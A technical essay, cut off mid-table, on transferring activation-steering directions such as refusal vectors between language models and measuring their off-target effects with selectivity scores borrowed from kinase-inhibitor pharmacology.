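# Measuring the side effects of steering directions transferred between language models

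## Steering directions, aligned reference models and off-target effects

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour as it generates text, without retraining it. A developer adds a fixed vector, called a steering direction, to the model's internal state to make the model more likely, for example, to refuse a request or answer briefly. Developers usually find the direction inside the model they want to steer. Some researchers instead take it from a second model, often because that model has safety behaviour that the first one lacks. Steering rarely changes only one behaviour, and moving a direction between models adds further ways for it to cause unintended changes.

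### Activations, directions and doses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of, typically, several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B). The numbers inside the model at any point are its activations. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, and this running total is the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual-stream vector at a given token and layer as the sum of the token's input embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Later layers take this sum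 as their input, so a vector added at one layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

The most common way to compute a direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher collects two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour or concept and one that does not, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token. If μ₁ is the mean activation over the first set and μ₀ the mean over the second, the direction is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, usually scaled to length 1. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many concepts as directions in its activation space.

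Steering then consists of one addition, made at token after token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction at length 1, and α sets how far to push.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation. Two harmful requests produce the activations (6, 6) and (8, 4), with mean (7, 5), and two harmless requests produce (2, 3) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 2). The difference of means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A new request produces h = (3, 4), which also has length 5. Steering with α = 2.5 gives h′ = (3, 4) + 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 5.5).

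An α of 2.5 means little without knowing how large the model's activations are, and their size differs enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance of individual activation values within a class of texts at about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore multiply α by the median length of the steered model's activations on ordinary text, which expresses the strength of the push as a dose that readers can compare across models. In the example, if the normal length is 5, the dose is 0.5.

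### Why borrow a direction

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to a specialty such as medicine or programming. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) explain in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* that it can weaken the model's safety behaviour even when the training data is harmless, while general-purpose models typically keep theirs. A developer can then find the steering direction in the general model, called the reference model, and use it to steer the specialised one, called the recipient model.

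Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early form of this idea in *InferAligner*, using Meta's LLaMA2 models. The reference was LLaMA2-CHAT, which was trained to be safe, and the recipients were copies of the plain LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on finance, medicine or mathematics. At each layer of LLaMA2-CHAT, they computed the difference between mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They added these vectors to the recipient's activations at all token positions in a block of middle layers, but only when a gate classed the request as harmful. The gate used a second set of vectors, computed in the recipient, and classed a request as harmful if its activation lay far enough along the recipient's own harmful-versus-harmless direction.

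In the finance model, the share of harmful instructions that drew a harmful response fell from 38.4% to 0.0%. For jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, it fell from 48.2% to 0.2%. Accuracy on finance tasks stayed at 92.9%. In the medical and mathematical models, harmful responses also fell to zero, and accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place.

That unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the vectors are free of side effects, because the test questions on finance, medicine and mathematics are harmless. A working gate leaves steering off for such questions, so the researchers are in effect scoring the unsteered model. Wang and colleagues also describe a simpler variant in which an open gate triggers a fixed refusal message without a borrowed vector, and they expect it to have a similar effect. Much of the protection may therefore come from detecting harmful requests,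 while the borrowed vectors contribute refusals that include reasons.

There was still a case for borrowing vectors from another model. When Wang and colleagues tried vectors from the fine-tuned model, adding them did not effectively reduce harmful responses. Subtracting them did, but the answers became vague and sometimes irrelevant, often scoring between 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point safety scale. The recipient's activations could be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but not to produce a clear refusal. The case for borrowing will not hold for every recipient. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can rebuild the refusal direction in the recipient from the same prompts. Most of the models they tested also already refused most harmful requests.

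InferAligner needed no conversion step because its reference and recipient models shared a base model and had the same number of layers and activation dimensions. Unrelated models may have activations of different sizes, and a vector of 4,000 numbers cannot be added to an activation of 5,000. Even where the sizes match, the same position in the vector can stand for different things. Later methods by Gan and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues work between unrelated models by using a map, a function that converts the reference model's activations into the recipient's. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction between models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The converted direction is called a transferred direction, and the natural comparison is with the native direction, which the same recipe produces in the recipient itself.

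### Where off-target effects come from

An off-target effect is a change that steering causes in any behaviour or ability other than the intended one. It can be an improvement. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some weak interventions improved scores on measures they did not target. With a transferred direction, unintended changes can arise at three points.

The direction may already mix several behaviours in the reference model. Suppose that in the two-number example the first number tracks refusal and the second tracks formal wording. The harmful requests in the sample happened to be more formal than the harmless ones, so the difference of means reflects both properties, and a push that raises refusal by 2 also raises formality by 1.5. If the two sets had been equally formal, the direction would have been (1, 0), which leaves formality unchanged. *Contrastive Covariance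 Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as properties that can enter a direction this way, and warns that hidden imbalances can remain even after a researcher balances the prompts.

In one case the direction captured only the unwanted property. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors built from the difference between a model's successes and failures on logic questions. When the right answer was "contradiction", the model succeeded by outputting that label and failed by outputting "entailment", so a vector meant to represent better reasoning instead represented a preference for one label. In other cases the mixture is partial. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, used a small neural network to break an "unsafe" direction into components, some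 of which were related to rejecting requests. Removing these components produced targeted changes in behaviour, which is good evidence that they affect the model and are not just a way of describing the vector.

Converting a direction between models can add errors. Armstrong and colleagues measured recovery, the transferred direction's effect as a share of the native direction's effect. Refusal steering recovered 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions, 102% when they added unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting data, and 2% with a map fitted only on school mathematics. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and compared steering with probing, which uses a direction to detect a concept. Transferred steering directions kept less of their effect than transferred probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs, but the results for nine of the 12 were too uncertain to classify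 under criteria fixed beforehand.

Poor recovery can mean more side effects as well as a weaker intended effect, because researchers usually rescale the converted vector to a standard length. If the recipient's native direction is (1, 0) and a bad map returns (0.6, 0.8), the vector applies 60% of the intended push and a larger push, 80%, in a perpendicular direction. Good recovery is reassuring only about the intended behaviour, since a direction could recover 102% of the refusal effect and still disturb other behaviours more than the native direction does.

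Finally, a vector may affect the recipient differently even if it is the same in every relevant respect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues report that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. They hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions and so entangles behaviours that used to be separate. If they are right, this is a problem for transferred safety directions, since the recipients are typically fine-tuned models. Models also differ in sensitivity. Armstrong and colleagues found that the dose at which a model's own refusal direction took effect ranged from 0.1 in one model to 0.8 in several others.

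Measuring a side effect under three conditions could help locate its cause: the original direction in the reference model, the native direction in the recipient, and the transferred direction in the recipient. If the side effect appears in all three, it probably comes from the prompts. If it appears only with the transferred direction, that suggests the map is the cause. If both directions produce it in the recipient but it is absent in the reference model, that suggests the cause is the recipient. This method is a proposal, and the causes can overlap.

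### Specificity and selectivity

The specificity of a steering effect is the degree to which it depends on the particular direction used rather than on any disturbance of equal size. Researchers test it by adding control directions, such as random vectors of the same length. In the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, random directions recovered at most 1% of the native effect, so the transferred direction was highly specific. However, they also cite Syed (2026), who mapped a misalignment direction across four model families and found that random controls changed behaviour about as much as the mapped direction did.

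Selectivity is the degree to which the effects of steering stay within the intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a clear failure of selectivity in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with a feature, a direction found by dictionary learning, that was active in discussions of gender bias. Turning it up across the range that left general abilities largely intact raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, so the off-target effect was the larger of the two.

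A steering direction can have a meaningful effect on its target and still change many other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours on a four-point scale in three models while steering one behaviour at a time. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, whereas the real directions each shifted roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours by a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A control experiment alone would have shown that the directions were meaningful, but not how many other behaviours they changed. Developers also cannot reliably predict these side effects from the similarity between directions, which explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another.

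Papers use these terms differently. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), for instance, uses "specificity" to mean whether an intervention alters only the target property, which is selectivity as defined above.

Poor selectivity is a problem for steering in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared methods on eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew as the intended effect grew, and no activation steering method was clearly better than instructing the model in its prompt.

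### The order of work

Measuring the side effects of a transferred direction takes six steps, each of which depends on those before it. No published study has run the whole sequence on a transferred direction. Armstrong and colleagues covered conversion, doses and controls for refusal. Ong and colleagues measured a broad set of behaviours, but with directions found in the same model. Setting limits on side effects before testing is a proposal by analogy with drug screening, where researchers test a compound against many targets besides the intended one.

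1. Convert the direction with a map and compare its effect with that of the native direction.
2. Find the usable doses, from the weakest that has a measurable effect to the strongest that leaves the text coherent.
3. Run controls of the same size at those doses. If random vectors do as much, a study of the direction's side effects has little point.
4. Run the behaviour panel, a fixed set of behaviours and abilities measured with and without steering.
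5. Stress safety with harmful requests and jailbreaks, including for directions that have nothing to do with safety.
6. Decide whether the direction is precise enough to use, by comparing the results with limits fixed before the first measurement.

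## How drug researchers measure selectivity, and what carries over

Drug researchers have studied selectivity most thoroughly in kinase inhibitors, a large class of drugs used mainly against cancer. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, which often switches those molecules on or off. Humans have more than 500 kinases, and nearly all have a similar pocket for ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. Most inhibitors block that pocket, so a compound designed for one kinase usually binds others too. Researchers have developed broad tests to find these unintended targets, and scores to summarise the results. Steering researchers can borrow both, but they need to take more care with the scores than with the tests.

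### Testing one compound against hundreds of proteins

In a kinase panel, a laboratory tests one compound separately against each of several hundred kinases. A common method is to mix the kinase with the compound and a second molecule, which is fixed to a surface and competes with the compound for the same pocket on the kinase. The more strongly the compound binds, the less kinase ends up on the surface. Mills, Hug and colleagues (2026), in *Polypharmacology is an enduring and nearly universal property of kinase inhibitors*, used this method to test 192 compounds against 468 kinases at four concentrations, from 12.5 to 10,000 nanomolar. They discarded about 1% of the resulting curves because binding did not increase with concentration.

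Laboratories usually report such results as a dissociation constant, Kd. This is the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the molecules of a given protein, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. At a concentration c, the occupied share is:

occupied share = c / (c + Kd)

A compound at 1 μM occupies 99.9% of a kinase if its Kd for that kinase is 1 nM, 50% if the Kd is 1 μM, and 9% if the Kd is 10 μM.

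IC50, a related measure, is the concentration of a compound that halves the kinase's activity. Compounds that bind a kinase generally inhibit it, but *Pharmacological approaches to understanding protein kinase signaling networks* notes that a compound can bind a kinase without affecting what the enzyme does. IC50 depends on how much ATP is competing for the pocket, whereas Kd does not.

Full dose-response curves are expensive. Mills and colleagues estimate that ten-point enzyme tests of 200 compounds on 500 targets would cost about $10 million. Many laboratories therefore work in two stages. In *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases* (2017), Drewry, Wells and colleagues first tested 645 inhibitors once each, at 1 μM, against 392 human kinases. They kept the 357 compounds that strongly inhibited fewer than 4% of the kinases, and measured Kd only where the first test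 had shown more than 80% inhibition. The first stage had a false positive rate below 0.5%.

Steering researchers could likewise test the whole behaviour panel at one steering strength, then test the behaviours that change at further strengths. The first strength would have to be at least as high as any planned for use, since a weaker one could miss side effects that appear only at higher strengths.

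### Five selectivity scores

A panel produces hundreds of numbers per compound, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce them to one. The simplest is the selectivity score, which *A quantitative analysis of kinase inhibitor selectivity* (2008) introduced in a study of 38 inhibitors and 317 kinases:

S(x) = (number of kinases with Kd below x) / (number of kinases tested)

A low score means high selectivity. The score's weakness is that it depends on the threshold x. *A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity* (Uitdehaag and Zaman, 2011) gives an example with two compounds. One binds two kinases at 1 nM each. The other binds one kinase at 1 nM and a second at 1 μM, a thousand times more weakly. With a threshold of 3 μM, both compounds have two hits and the same S(3 μM), although the second is more selective.

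A strict threshold causes a different problem because it can make weak binders look perfectly selective. Bosc, Meyer and Bonnet (2017), in *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research*, found two compounds that bound nothing tightly enough to pass their strictest threshold. Both scored zero, the value for perfect selectivity, so the researchers left them unranked. A steering direction that does nothing would also get a perfect score, which is one reason to confirm that a direction has its intended effect before measuring its selectivity.

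The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, needs no threshold. Researchers sort the percentages of inhibition at one concentration from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, and calculate:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if a compound inhibits every kinase equally, and approaches 1 if nearly all the inhibition falls on one kinase in a large panel. Its main weakness is that it depends on the compound's concentration. Suppose a compound binds three kinases with Kd values of 10 nM, 1 μM and 10 μM. At 0.1 μM it occupies 91%, 9% and 1% of them, and G is 0.59. At 10 μM it occupies 99.9%, 91% and 50%, and G falls to 0.14. Likewise, any steering score calculated from effect sizes at one dose applies only to that dose.

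The partition index avoids this by using binding constants. It describes an imaginary mixture of all the kinases in the panel, with far more kinase than compound, and gives the fraction of the compound that would end up on one reference kinase. With Kₐ = 1/Kd as the strength of binding:

P = Kₐ(reference) / Σ Kₐ

If the reference is the most tightly bound kinase, the index is called P_max, and a value near 1 means high selectivity. The index does not depend on how the rest of the compound is distributed among the other kinases. Uitdehaag and Zaman compare a compound that binds one kinase at 1 nM and ten more at 10 nM with a compound that binds two kinases, both at 1 nM. P_max is 0.5 for both compounds, because half of each is bound to the reference kinase. The index also depends on which kinase is chosen as the reference, and any error in measuring that kinase's Kd has a large effect on the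 result.

Uitdehaag and Zaman's own proposal, selectivity entropy, takes the whole distribution into account. The calculation has three steps: convert each Kd to a Kₐ, divide each Kₐ by the total to get a share pᵢ, and combine the shares:

S_sel = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A compound that binds only one kinase has an entropy of 0. One that binds two kinases at 1 nM each has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. If the second Kd is 1 μM instead, the shares are 0.999 and 0.001 and the entropy is 0.0079, so entropy distinguishes the two compounds that tied on S(3 μM). Entropy also separates the pair that tied on P_max, at 1.84 for the compound with eleven targets and 0.69 for the one with two. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough number of equally bound targets, which is 2 for an entropy of 0.69 and about 6 for 1.84. Uitdehaag and Zaman suggest calling a kinase inhibitor selective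 if its entropy is below about 2.

Entropy has weaknesses too. A compound that binds two kinases equally has an entropy of 0.69 whether the laboratory tested 10 kinases or 100, although the second result is much stronger evidence of selectivity. Adding a newly discovered target of the compound to the panel also changes the score.

Bosc and colleagues proposed the window score, which counts how many kinases a compound binds almost as tightly as its favourite. They use a logarithmic scale, pKd = −log₁₀ Kd (with Kd in moles per litre), on which one unit is a factor of ten:

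WS(x) = (number of kinases with pKd within x of the highest) / (number of kinases tested)

Researchers also have to choose the width of the window. Staurosporine is known for binding most kinases, but with a window of half a unit it ranked third most selective of 72 compounds, because its tightest binding was so strong that nearly all its other binding fell outside the window. Bosc and colleagues concluded that no score was clearly best and recommended using two that do not correlate closely, such as the window score and entropy.

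The scores can give sharply conflicting results for real compounds. The table gives values that Uitdehaag and Zaman list for five inhibitors on a panel of 290 kinases.

| Compound | Gini | S(3 μM) | P_max | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-103 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Imatinib | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| SB-431542 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| Sunitinib | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 2.05 |
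| Staurosporine | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 2.91 |

PI-103 and staurosporine are at opposite ends of the range on every score except the Gini coefficient, which places them close together. Bosc and colleagues also found that the Gini coefficient ranked compounds differently from the other scores, and advised caution in using it on large panels.

Sunitinib and SB-431542 have nearly the same P_max, but sunitinib inhibits 181 kinases below 3 μM and SB-431542 inhibits only five. SB-431542 binds four kinases about equally, so no single kinase holds a large share of it. Entropy separates the two compounds better, though perhaps by less than those counts suggest. Uitdehaag and Zaman took the P_max values from an earlier paper, and some of those values cannot come from the same calculation as the entropies, so small differences between these columns mean little. For example, an entropy of 2.91 implies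 a P_max of at least 0.05, but the listed value is 0.02.

A compound's selectivity score depends on which kinases the panel includes. PI-103 looks like the most selective compound in the study, but the panel left out PI3-kinase, which PI-103 is known to inhibit along with another kinase, mTOR. A behaviour panel that left out a steering direction's main side effect would likewise make the direction look more selective than it is.

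### Safety panels and the therapeutic window

Kinase panels cover the relatives of the intended target. Drug companies also run safety panels of proteins with known links to harm, whether or not they resemble the target. *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes, Brown and colleagues, 2012) described the practice at four large companies and recommended 44 targets. According to *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025), these are 24 membrane receptors, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two nuclear receptors and only one kinase. The best known target is hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can fatally disturb heart rhythm, and it is the only target that both US and European regulators require companies to test every new drug against.

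No standard list exists beyond that. *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), a survey of 18 companies, reports that safety screening is standard practice but that panels may vary substantially. Most contain about 70 to 200 targets, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*. They searched genetic and drug databases for proteins linked to disorders in 22 organ systems. They found more than 11,000 and selected 500 for a core panel, so even in drug development, safety panels cover only a sample of a much longer list.

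A behaviour panel for steering needs to test both close relatives of the intended behaviour and safety. If the intended behaviour is refusal, its close relatives might include apologising, moralising and hedging. The safety tests would cover behaviours that matter whatever the direction is for, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully.

Finding that a drug binds a protein does not show that it will do so in a patient, because the dose may be too low. The therapeutic window is the range of doses that are high enough to work but low enough to avoid unacceptable side effects. *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* gives the usual formula for a related number, the therapeutic index:

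TI = TD50 / ED50

ED50 is the dose that has the desired effect in half of the subjects, and TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half of them. The therapeutic index is TD50 divided by ED50. If a drug has an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg for liver damage, its index is 10. If it also has a TD50 of 30 mg for severe nausea, its index for nausea is 3. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* points out that the result depends heavily on which toxic effect is used. A steering direction would likewise have a separate index for each side effect, and the side effect with the lowest index would set the highest acceptable dose.

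Researchers calculate a drug's safety margin for an individual protein by dividing the concentration at which the drug has half its maximal effect on the protein (AC50) by the highest concentration of unbound drug in patients' blood. In *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (2023), Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues tested 1,958 drugs with a collection of 200 safety assays, though not every drug in every assay. Where they could calculate margins, the median was 2.4 for intended targets, 80 for known off-target effects and 353 for previously unpublished ones. Most of the off-target effects would therefore probably not occur at normal doses.

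Two drugs in the study show that binding data can mislead when the dose is ignored. Sunitinib was active in 51% of its assays, but its concentration in patients is so low that only its effect on the intended target had a margin of 10 or less. The antibiotic cefepime had no activity below 10 μM, the usual cut-off, but patients receive so much of it that six weak off-target effects could matter. For steering, the equivalent margin would be the dose at which a side effect reaches half its maximum, divided by the dose in use.

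Safety margins should not replace the raw data. When Sutherland and colleagues compared their measurements with reported side effects, AC50 alone usually had a stronger statistical association with them than the safety margin did. They also tested links between targets and side effects from earlier reviews, and could not confirm 64% of them. A plausible reason for including a test in a panel is weaker evidence than a demonstrated link to harm.

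A drug can be useful without being highly selective. Imatinib, an approved cancer drug, binds about 7% of the kinase panel below 3 μM. Bosc and colleagues cite it as evidence that safety does not depend on selectivity alone, as long as the dose stays within the therapeutic window. Mills and colleagues found that approved kinase inhibitors were no more selective than those that failed in clinical trials. Among the approved drugs, the official target was the most tightly bound kinase in only 23% of the cases they examined. Uitdehaag and Zaman found a similar pattern in a smaller set, and suggest that some cancer drugs may need several targets to work.

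This is a fair argument against requiring a steering direction to change only one behaviour, but it does not justify using a direction whose side effects are unknown. Approved drugs have passed clinical trials in which doctors looked directly for harm, and cancer patients may accept side effects that would be intolerable in a drug for a mild condition.

### Scoring two steering directions

An invented example shows how these scores apply to steering. Researchers test two vectors on a panel of 20 behaviours, and each vector raises the intended behaviour by 1.2 points on a rating scale. Vector A also changes three other behaviours, by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points, while vector B changes one other, by 0.6 points. The rest do not change.

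The entropy calculation uses the sizes of the effects in place of binding strengths. Vector A's effects add up to 1.8, so their shares of the total are 0.67, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.06, and the entropy is about 0.97. Vector B's effects also add up to 1.8, but their shares are 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is about 0.64.

| Score | Vector A | Vector B | More selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.64 | B |
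| Gini coefficient | 0.89 | 0.92 | B |
| Partition index for the intended behaviour | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| Share of behaviours that change by more than 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | B |
| Share of behaviours that change by more than 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |
| Share of behaviours within 0.7 of the largest effect | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |

Which vector ranks higher depends on the score used, and changing the threshold for the selectivity score can reverse the ranking. Anyone who chose the score after seeing the results could make either vector look better.

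Now suppose that vector B's one side effect is to lower refusal of harmful requests by 0.6 points, while vector A makes the model slightly more formal, wordy and apologetic. Vector B is clearly worse for safety, but its entropy is still lower, because entropy depends only on how the effects are distributed, not on which behaviours they involve. A vector that left the intended behaviour unchanged and affected only refusal would have an entropy of 0, the best possible score.

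Drugs can present the same problem. Mills and colleagues found that alectinib, a lung cancer drug aimed at the kinase ALK, also inhibits PHKG2, part of a liver enzyme. The IC50 is 0.64 nM for ALK and 33 nM for PHKG2. Calculated from those two values alone, alectinib's entropy would be about 0.09, which suggests excellent selectivity. But its peak concentration in patients is about 40 times the IC50 for PHKG2, and liver toxicity is a recognised side effect. Mills and colleagues suspect that inhibiting PHKG2 causes the toxicity, but they have not shown this. The amount of drug free to bind may also be much lower than the peak concentration.

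Pharmacologists have proposed several remedies. *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing* (Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio, 2022) compares a compound's binding to one chosen target with its average binding to the others. This comparison would prevent a vector that affects only refusal from getting a perfect score for some other intended behaviour. It would not distinguish vectors A and B, because their side effects have the same average. The paper also describes an existing score that penalises a compound for hitting off-targets the user has named.

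A penalty for lost refusal would distinguish the two vectors. If a point of lost refusal counts five times as much as a point of any other side effect, vector B's total rises from 0.6 to 3.0, while vector A's stays at 0.6. But the factor of five is a judgement about harm that can't be derived from measurements of the vectors. For drugs, Uitdehaag and Zaman give the simpler advice of monitoring binding separately for each target that matters. For steering, that means reporting the change in refusal separately, whatever the overall score.

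### Where the analogy fails

Binding strengths are always positive, but steering can make a behaviour less common as well as more common, so some effects are negative. This is a problem for entropy, which uses the logarithm of each effect's share of the total. Effects of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.6 add up to 1.2, which gives shares of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and a negative share has no logarithm. Ignoring the signs, as in the example of vectors A and B, makes the calculation possible but counts an increase in refusal the same as a decrease.

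For safety panels, Sutherland and colleagues treat activating a receptor and blocking it as separate effects because the harms can differ. Activating the α1A adrenergic receptor can disturb heart rhythm, for example, while blocking it can make blood pressure drop when a patient stands up. A panel for steering directions could similarly have separate entries for wrongly refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

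Behaviours also overlap in a way that proteins do not, because two tests of refusal may measure the same thing, while two kinases are separate molecules however similar they are. If researchers replaced the one refusal test in the example with three near-identical ones, vector B would show three side effects of 0.6, and its entropy would rise from 0.64 to 1.33 without any change in the vector. Grouping related tests reduces the problem, but researchers have to decide which tests belong together. Some changes are also part of the intended one, so it would be odd to call them side effects. For instance, a model steered towards short answers will give fewer examples.

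Kinase researchers know roughly how many kinases their panels miss. In 2017, Drewry and colleagues counted 436 human kinases that commercial laboratories could test, out of just over 500. Nobody can list all the behaviours of a language model, so nobody can say what percentage of them a panel covers. A low entropy means only that the effects were concentrated among the behaviours tested. Researchers can still compare two directions on the same panel, but scores from different panels are hard to compare, even for drugs.

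The most serious difference is between binding constants and behavioural scores. Kd describes a compound and a protein under given conditions, and a Kd of 1 nM means binding a thousand times as tight as a Kd of 1 μM. A change of 0.6 points on a rating scale depends on the dose, the prompts and the person or model doing the rating, and a 0.6-point change in formality may not be as large as a 0.6-point change in honesty. The shares in the entropy formula correspond to molecules divided among proteins, but a language model has nothing that divides among behaviours in this way.

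Small random errors can overwhelm the entropy score. Suppose a vector changes its intended behaviour by 1.2 points and has no real effect on 60 others, but measurement noise makes each of those appear to change by 0.02. The entropy is 2.74, and a kinase inhibitor with that score would count as unselective. This hardly happens in a kinase panel because binding strengths vary over such a wide range. For example, a compound with one Kd of 1 nM and 60 of 10 μM has an entropy of about 0.06. Researchers could set changes smaller than the noise to zero before calculating the entropy, but that brings back the arbitrary threshold that entropy was supposed to avoid.

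The EC50 for each behaviour, the dose at which steering produces half its maximal effect, would be a closer equivalent of a binding constant. It would put all behaviours on a common dose scale and let researchers calculate safety margins. However, it requires a fitted dose-response curve for every behaviour, and some behaviours may not reach a maximum before the model's text becomes incoherent.

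## Carrying a direction from the reference model to the recipient model

To use a steering direction in another model, researchers either copy it unchanged, which requires two closely related models, or convert it with a map. If they fit a map, they choose its form, the layers it connects and the prompts used to fit it. In experiments on refusal, the choice of prompts has mattered much more than the form of the map.

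### Copying within one lineage

InferAligner could copy its vectors unchanged because its reference and recipient models shared a base model. Gan and colleagues describe a similar method, SafetyLock, which takes the safety direction from the version of the recipient that existed before fine-tuning weakened its refusals. They note that developers often don't have access to that version.

Copying a direction adds no conversion error, but it doesn't correct for any change fine-tuning has made to how the recipient represents the behaviour. Researchers can also fit a map between models in the same lineage. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between base models and their fine-tuned versions, and used them to switch behaviours on and off.

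### Fitting a linear map

A simple choice is a linear map fitted by ridge regression. Researchers run both models on the same prompts and record one activation per prompt in each. The reference model's activations form the rows of a table X, and the recipient's form the rows of a table Y. Subtracting the average rows, μ_X and μ_Y, gives the centred tables X_c and Y_c. The map is then:

W = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀY_c

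M(x) = (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y

The matrix W has one row for each number in a reference activation and one column for each number in a recipient activation, so the two activations can differ in size. I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small, which limits how closely the map can fit noise. Armstrong and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They then try 11 values of λ between 0.001 and 100 and keep the value that best predicts each prompt from all the others.

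A difference-of-means direction is the gap between two average activations, x̄_A for harmful prompts and x̄_B for harmless ones. Passing both averages through the map and subtracting gives:

M(x̄_A) − M(x̄_B) = (x̄_A − μ_X)W + μ_Y − (x̄_B − μ_X)W − μ_Y = (x̄_A − x̄_B)W

The constant terms cancel, so only W acts on the direction. In the two-number example from the first section, the harmful prompts had the mean (7, 5) and the harmless ones (3, 2), a difference of (4, 3). Suppose the recipient has three numbers per activation, the rows of W are (1.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), μ_X is (5, 3) and μ_Y is (10, 0, 2). The map sends the harmful mean to (13, 2, 3) and the harmless mean to (7, −1, 1). Their difference is (6, 3, 2), the same vector as (4, 3) multiplied by W. Dividing this vector by its length, 7, gives a direction of length 1, which can then be multiplied by the dose.

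The constant part of the map, μ_Y − μ_X W, is called the intercept. Here it is (2.5, −3, −0.5). Adding it to the converted direction would be a mistake and would give (8.5, 0, 1.5), in which the second component becomes zero. Making the same mistake with other directions would shift them all by the same vector, which is unrelated to their behaviours.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) give a conversion formula that adds the intercept. They fitted linear maps between two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on ten million tokens of either general text or a mixture of text and chat. Their converted vectors still removed refusals about as well as native ones. The effects of converted and native vectors were also highly correlated on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested. The intercept may have been small in these models,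 but adding it is an avoidable source of side effects.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also used linear maps in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They found that a map generalises across concepts, and that directions from smaller models can control larger ones. If maps do generalise this way, a developer could fit one and reuse it for many behaviours, although this depends heavily on the prompts used to fit it.

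### Rotations, neural networks and anchors

Some researchers restrict the map to a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which preserves lengths and angles. Finding the best such map is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the activations on the fitting prompts hardly vary along part of a direction, the data barely determine where that part should point in the recipient model. Ridge regression shrinks that part towards zero, while a rotation carries it over at full length, which is a reason to expect more side effects from rotations.

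In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) compared the two, along with a small neural network. They carried safety directions from language models into image generators, which convert a prompt into activations before producing an image. They computed each direction from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless texts. Then they counted how many of 4,703 risky prompts led to an image that at least one of two detectors flagged as unsafe.

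They also measured image quality on harmless captions. One measure, FID, is the distance between the generated images and a reference set, so lower is better. The table gives results for two generators, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model.

| Vector | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe images | Flux1-Schnell: FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | Z-Image-Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
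| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| Native | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Transferred, ridge | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
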